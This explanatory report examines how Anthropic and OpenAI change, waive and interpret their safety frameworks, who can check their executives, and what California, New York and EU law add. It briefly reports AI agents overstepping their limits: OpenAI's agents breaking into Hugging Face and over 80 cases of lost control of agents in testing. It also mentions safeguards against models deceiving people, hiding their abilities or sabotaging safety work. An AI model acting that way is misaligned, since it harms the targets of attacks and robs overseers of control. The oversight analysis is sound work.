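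Two earlier changes to Anthropic's safety policy came shortly before the company needed them. One dropped a 2023 promise to define the fourth safety level by the time the company reached the third. Anthropic made that change in March 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company's main version history didn't flag the change, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company has a defined process for updates and follows it rigorously.

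On May 14, eight days before the same release, Anthropic narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level was users getting around its filters. That may be correct. But unlike an engineer with an overdue test, leaders can revise a requirement a week before it applies, when they already know whether they can meet it.

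### Waiving and interpreting the rules

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends which safeguards a model needs. In the April 2025 version, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

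The framework allows the chief executive to reject the group's advice, so an evaluator could not report the release of a model against that advice as noncompliance. Anthropic gives its chief executive and RSO similar authority over Risk Reports, but it has no separate advisory group whose recommendation they could visibly reject.

OpenAI's leaders can override the group, but the company does not appear to have disclosed any case in which they did. They have also used their authority to be cautious. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations.

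Interpretation has caused more open conflict. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The safety report published with it, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, treated the model as the company's first to reach "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and applied the label as a precaution. The Preparedness Framework calls for extra safeguards at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety work.

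The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it needed the safeguards only if high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and that the company's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report.

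Calvin replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI may have meant this all along, but it handled the case poorly. It announced its reading together with the model that benefited from it. It also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It had no conclusive test for either the cyber threshold or autonomy, yet it assumed that the model had crossed the cyber threshold and relied on substitutes for an autonomy test to conclude that the safeguards weren't needed.

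Anthropic's RSO can also settle doubtful questions. The company has repeatedly adjusted its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the July 2026 revision, a model doesn't cross the threshold if overall progress is steady, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic explained the change and says the threshold has been hard to define. The definition matters because crossing the threshold can trigger an outside review and the two commitments to delay.

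### Do staff follow the policy less as a result?

The second premise fits Tyler's research, which found that people judge a rule partly by whether those in charge act fairly. There is much less evidence from AI companies. itbb cites a longtime critic who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast". If so, some staff believed the policy constrained the company more than it did, and they had reason to feel let down in February. But no company has published a survey of staff trust in the policy before and after such a change. Even Jacob Coxon, who resigned in protest, said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead.

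Staff might also react differently to each of the three powers. An engineer who reads a public explanation of why the board dropped a promise may disagree with the decision but still think the board had the right to make it. The same engineer would probably be angrier to learn that an executive had quietly skipped an approval that everyone else has to wait for.

Many employees will never find out about a waiver. Anthropic used to share its full Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff. Since July it has promised full copies to at least 200 of its 5,300 employees, or about 4%, while the rest get a lightly redacted version. It made the change to protect very sensitive information, which is a fair reason, but fewer people can now check what leaders have done.

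The conclusion is too strong as stated. If two people must approve any access to model weights, an engineer who has lost all respect for the policy still can't get access alone. Cynicism does more damage where the company relies on voluntary effort, such as when an employee notices a strange test result and has to decide whether to mention it.

A better reason for limiting leaders is that they can order staff to break the policy. Suppose an executive tells an engineer to skip a test that is due the next day. The engineer has to either refuse and risk the job or break the policy. Even an engineer with complete faith in the policy might obey the executive, so enforcement on staff can fail when a leader orders the breach, unless somebody can overrule that leader.

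### Who can act against an Anthropic executive

Anthropic's board can reverse an executive's decision or dismiss the executive. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the Trust elects three of the board's seven directors and shareholders elect another three. The seven co-founders hold a majority of the votes in the shareholder election. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

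If Dario Amodei released a model without the Risk Report approval that the RSP requires, the Trust's three directors would need a fourth vote to dismiss him. If the directors elected by the founders supported him, the seventh director would decide, and the Trust could not replace that director without the nominating committee's agreement. Amodei's sister Daniela, a founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent directors but exempts companies that someone else controls, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the Trust's power over the board, and has used it to seat her.

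The Trust can't dismiss an executive itself. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the filing for the 2026 stock market listing. Under the RSP, the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and can refuse to approve one that relies heavily on the risk from rivals. That refusal is its most direct power over a release. But the board could remove this power by amending the RSP, and it would only have to consult the Trust first.

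The founders vote through a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so outside shareholders can't outvote it. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so the chief executive alone doesn't control it. thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. The share expires 450 days after the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 days in a row.

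This structure protects the founders from investors who want them to spend less on safety, but also from almost anyone who thinks they spend too little. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with management would have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a critical column in the L.A. Times, likewise says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety.

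### OpenAI's committee and the lesson of 2023

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require more safeguards or halt a release. When the company restructured in October 2025, it kept the committee under the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business and can replace its directors. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

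On paper, a committee that can stop a launch has a stronger and faster power than Anthropic's Trust. The committee can demand reports, but it still depends on executives to tell it what is happening. It can't dismiss anyone. Several Foundation directors also sat on the board of the business when the new structure took effect.

The table shows what each body could do to an executive who broke the company's safety policy.

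| Body | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Reverse the decision or dismiss the executive | Needs a majority of seven directors |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Investigate and advise the board | Had only two members at the time of the filing |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Replace its own directors, refuse some Risk Reports | Can't dismiss an executive |
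| Founder LLC | Vote out the directors that shareholders elect | Its members include the top executives |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halt a release and demand reports | Can't dismiss an executive |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Replace the directors of the business | Some directors have sat on both boards |

A board can have the formal power to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he was back within five days, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and the staff, who held valuable equity. Two of the three directors who had dismissed him and lost the struggle resigned.

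The board had not accused Altman of breaking a safety policy, and it explained its decision badly. A committee might win more support if it could point to a written rule and a documented breach, and imposed a modest remedy such as a two-week delay. But when the value of employees' shares depends on the chief executive, the equity that discourages an engineer from faking a test also gives employees a reason to side with the chief executive against a board that threatens the share price.

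### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, makes part of a voluntary policy enforceable. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and avoid materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

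A company may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summarised the duty as adopting a plan and "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". The law therefore restricts waiving the framework much more than changing it. If an executive skips a required test on Monday and the board deletes the requirement on Friday, the company has still violated the framework that was in force on Monday.

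New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU's Code of Practice deals more directly with how a company treats its own people. Signatories to its safety chapter, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, promise to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level, from the board to operational teams. They promise to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. They also promise a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture include leaders explaining the framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

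A company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but it can't opt out of the EU's AI Act, which the Code helps companies comply with. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so a fine based on that year's revenue could approach or exceed $1 billion, about a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

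| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Begins January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August |
| Whom it binds | Large developers, with a few duties for smaller ones | Large developers | Developers that offer the most capable models in the EU |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeated violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
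| Does it bind contractors? | Not directly | Not directly | Not directly |
| Are contractors protected if they report a breach? | Not by SB 53 | Individual contractors, under a separate state labour law | Yes, including subcontractors' workers, under the EU's whistleblower rules |

None of these laws imposes duties on contractors, but a contractor's mistake can put the developer in breach. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company. If the developer promises in its framework that everyone with access will have an individual account, and a vendor's workers share a login, the developer has broken its promise. The developer therefore has a strong reason to write the rule into the vendor's contract and check that workers follow it.

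The laws also fine companies, not the executives who made the decision. US securities law requires Anthropic's chief executive, as the head of a listed company, to certify its financial reports personally, and he could go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. No equivalent rule applies to a Risk Report. A state could require a named executive to certify each year that the company had followed its framework, and penalize that executive personally for knowingly making a false certification. The company could still change its policy, but secretly waiving it would be much riskier.

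### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have fined any company under SB 53. When the Midas Project made its allegation in February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law.

The missing safeguards came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against deceptive or disobedient models in large-scale internal use.

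In September the Midas Project made a new complaint, summarised in Romanian in Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, a second document it published in May, OpenAI assigns each new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories. The Midas Project said OpenAI had published no such levels for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices meet legal requirements.

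OpenAI may have assigned the levels without publishing them. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework lacks the newer one's separate category for loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face attack had made most urgent. Having two overlapping frameworks also makes it easier for leaders to choose which rule to apply. Calvin complains that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal use, where an unreleased model can already do harm.

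On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the same attack, blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His two claims rest on older state laws against unfair or misleading business practices and public nuisances (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Using these laws may let the state avoid an argument over what OpenAI's framework meant.

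The complaint lists more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI, by its own report, lost control of agents during testing. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court treated each occasion as one violation, 80 would cost each defendant $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state's more important requests are that a judge order changes to how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

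No court has ruled on the claims. The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and its business, OpenAI Group, as defendants. The state can add others later, but so far it has named none of the executives who, according to the House members' letter, told worried employees that testing had to move fast.
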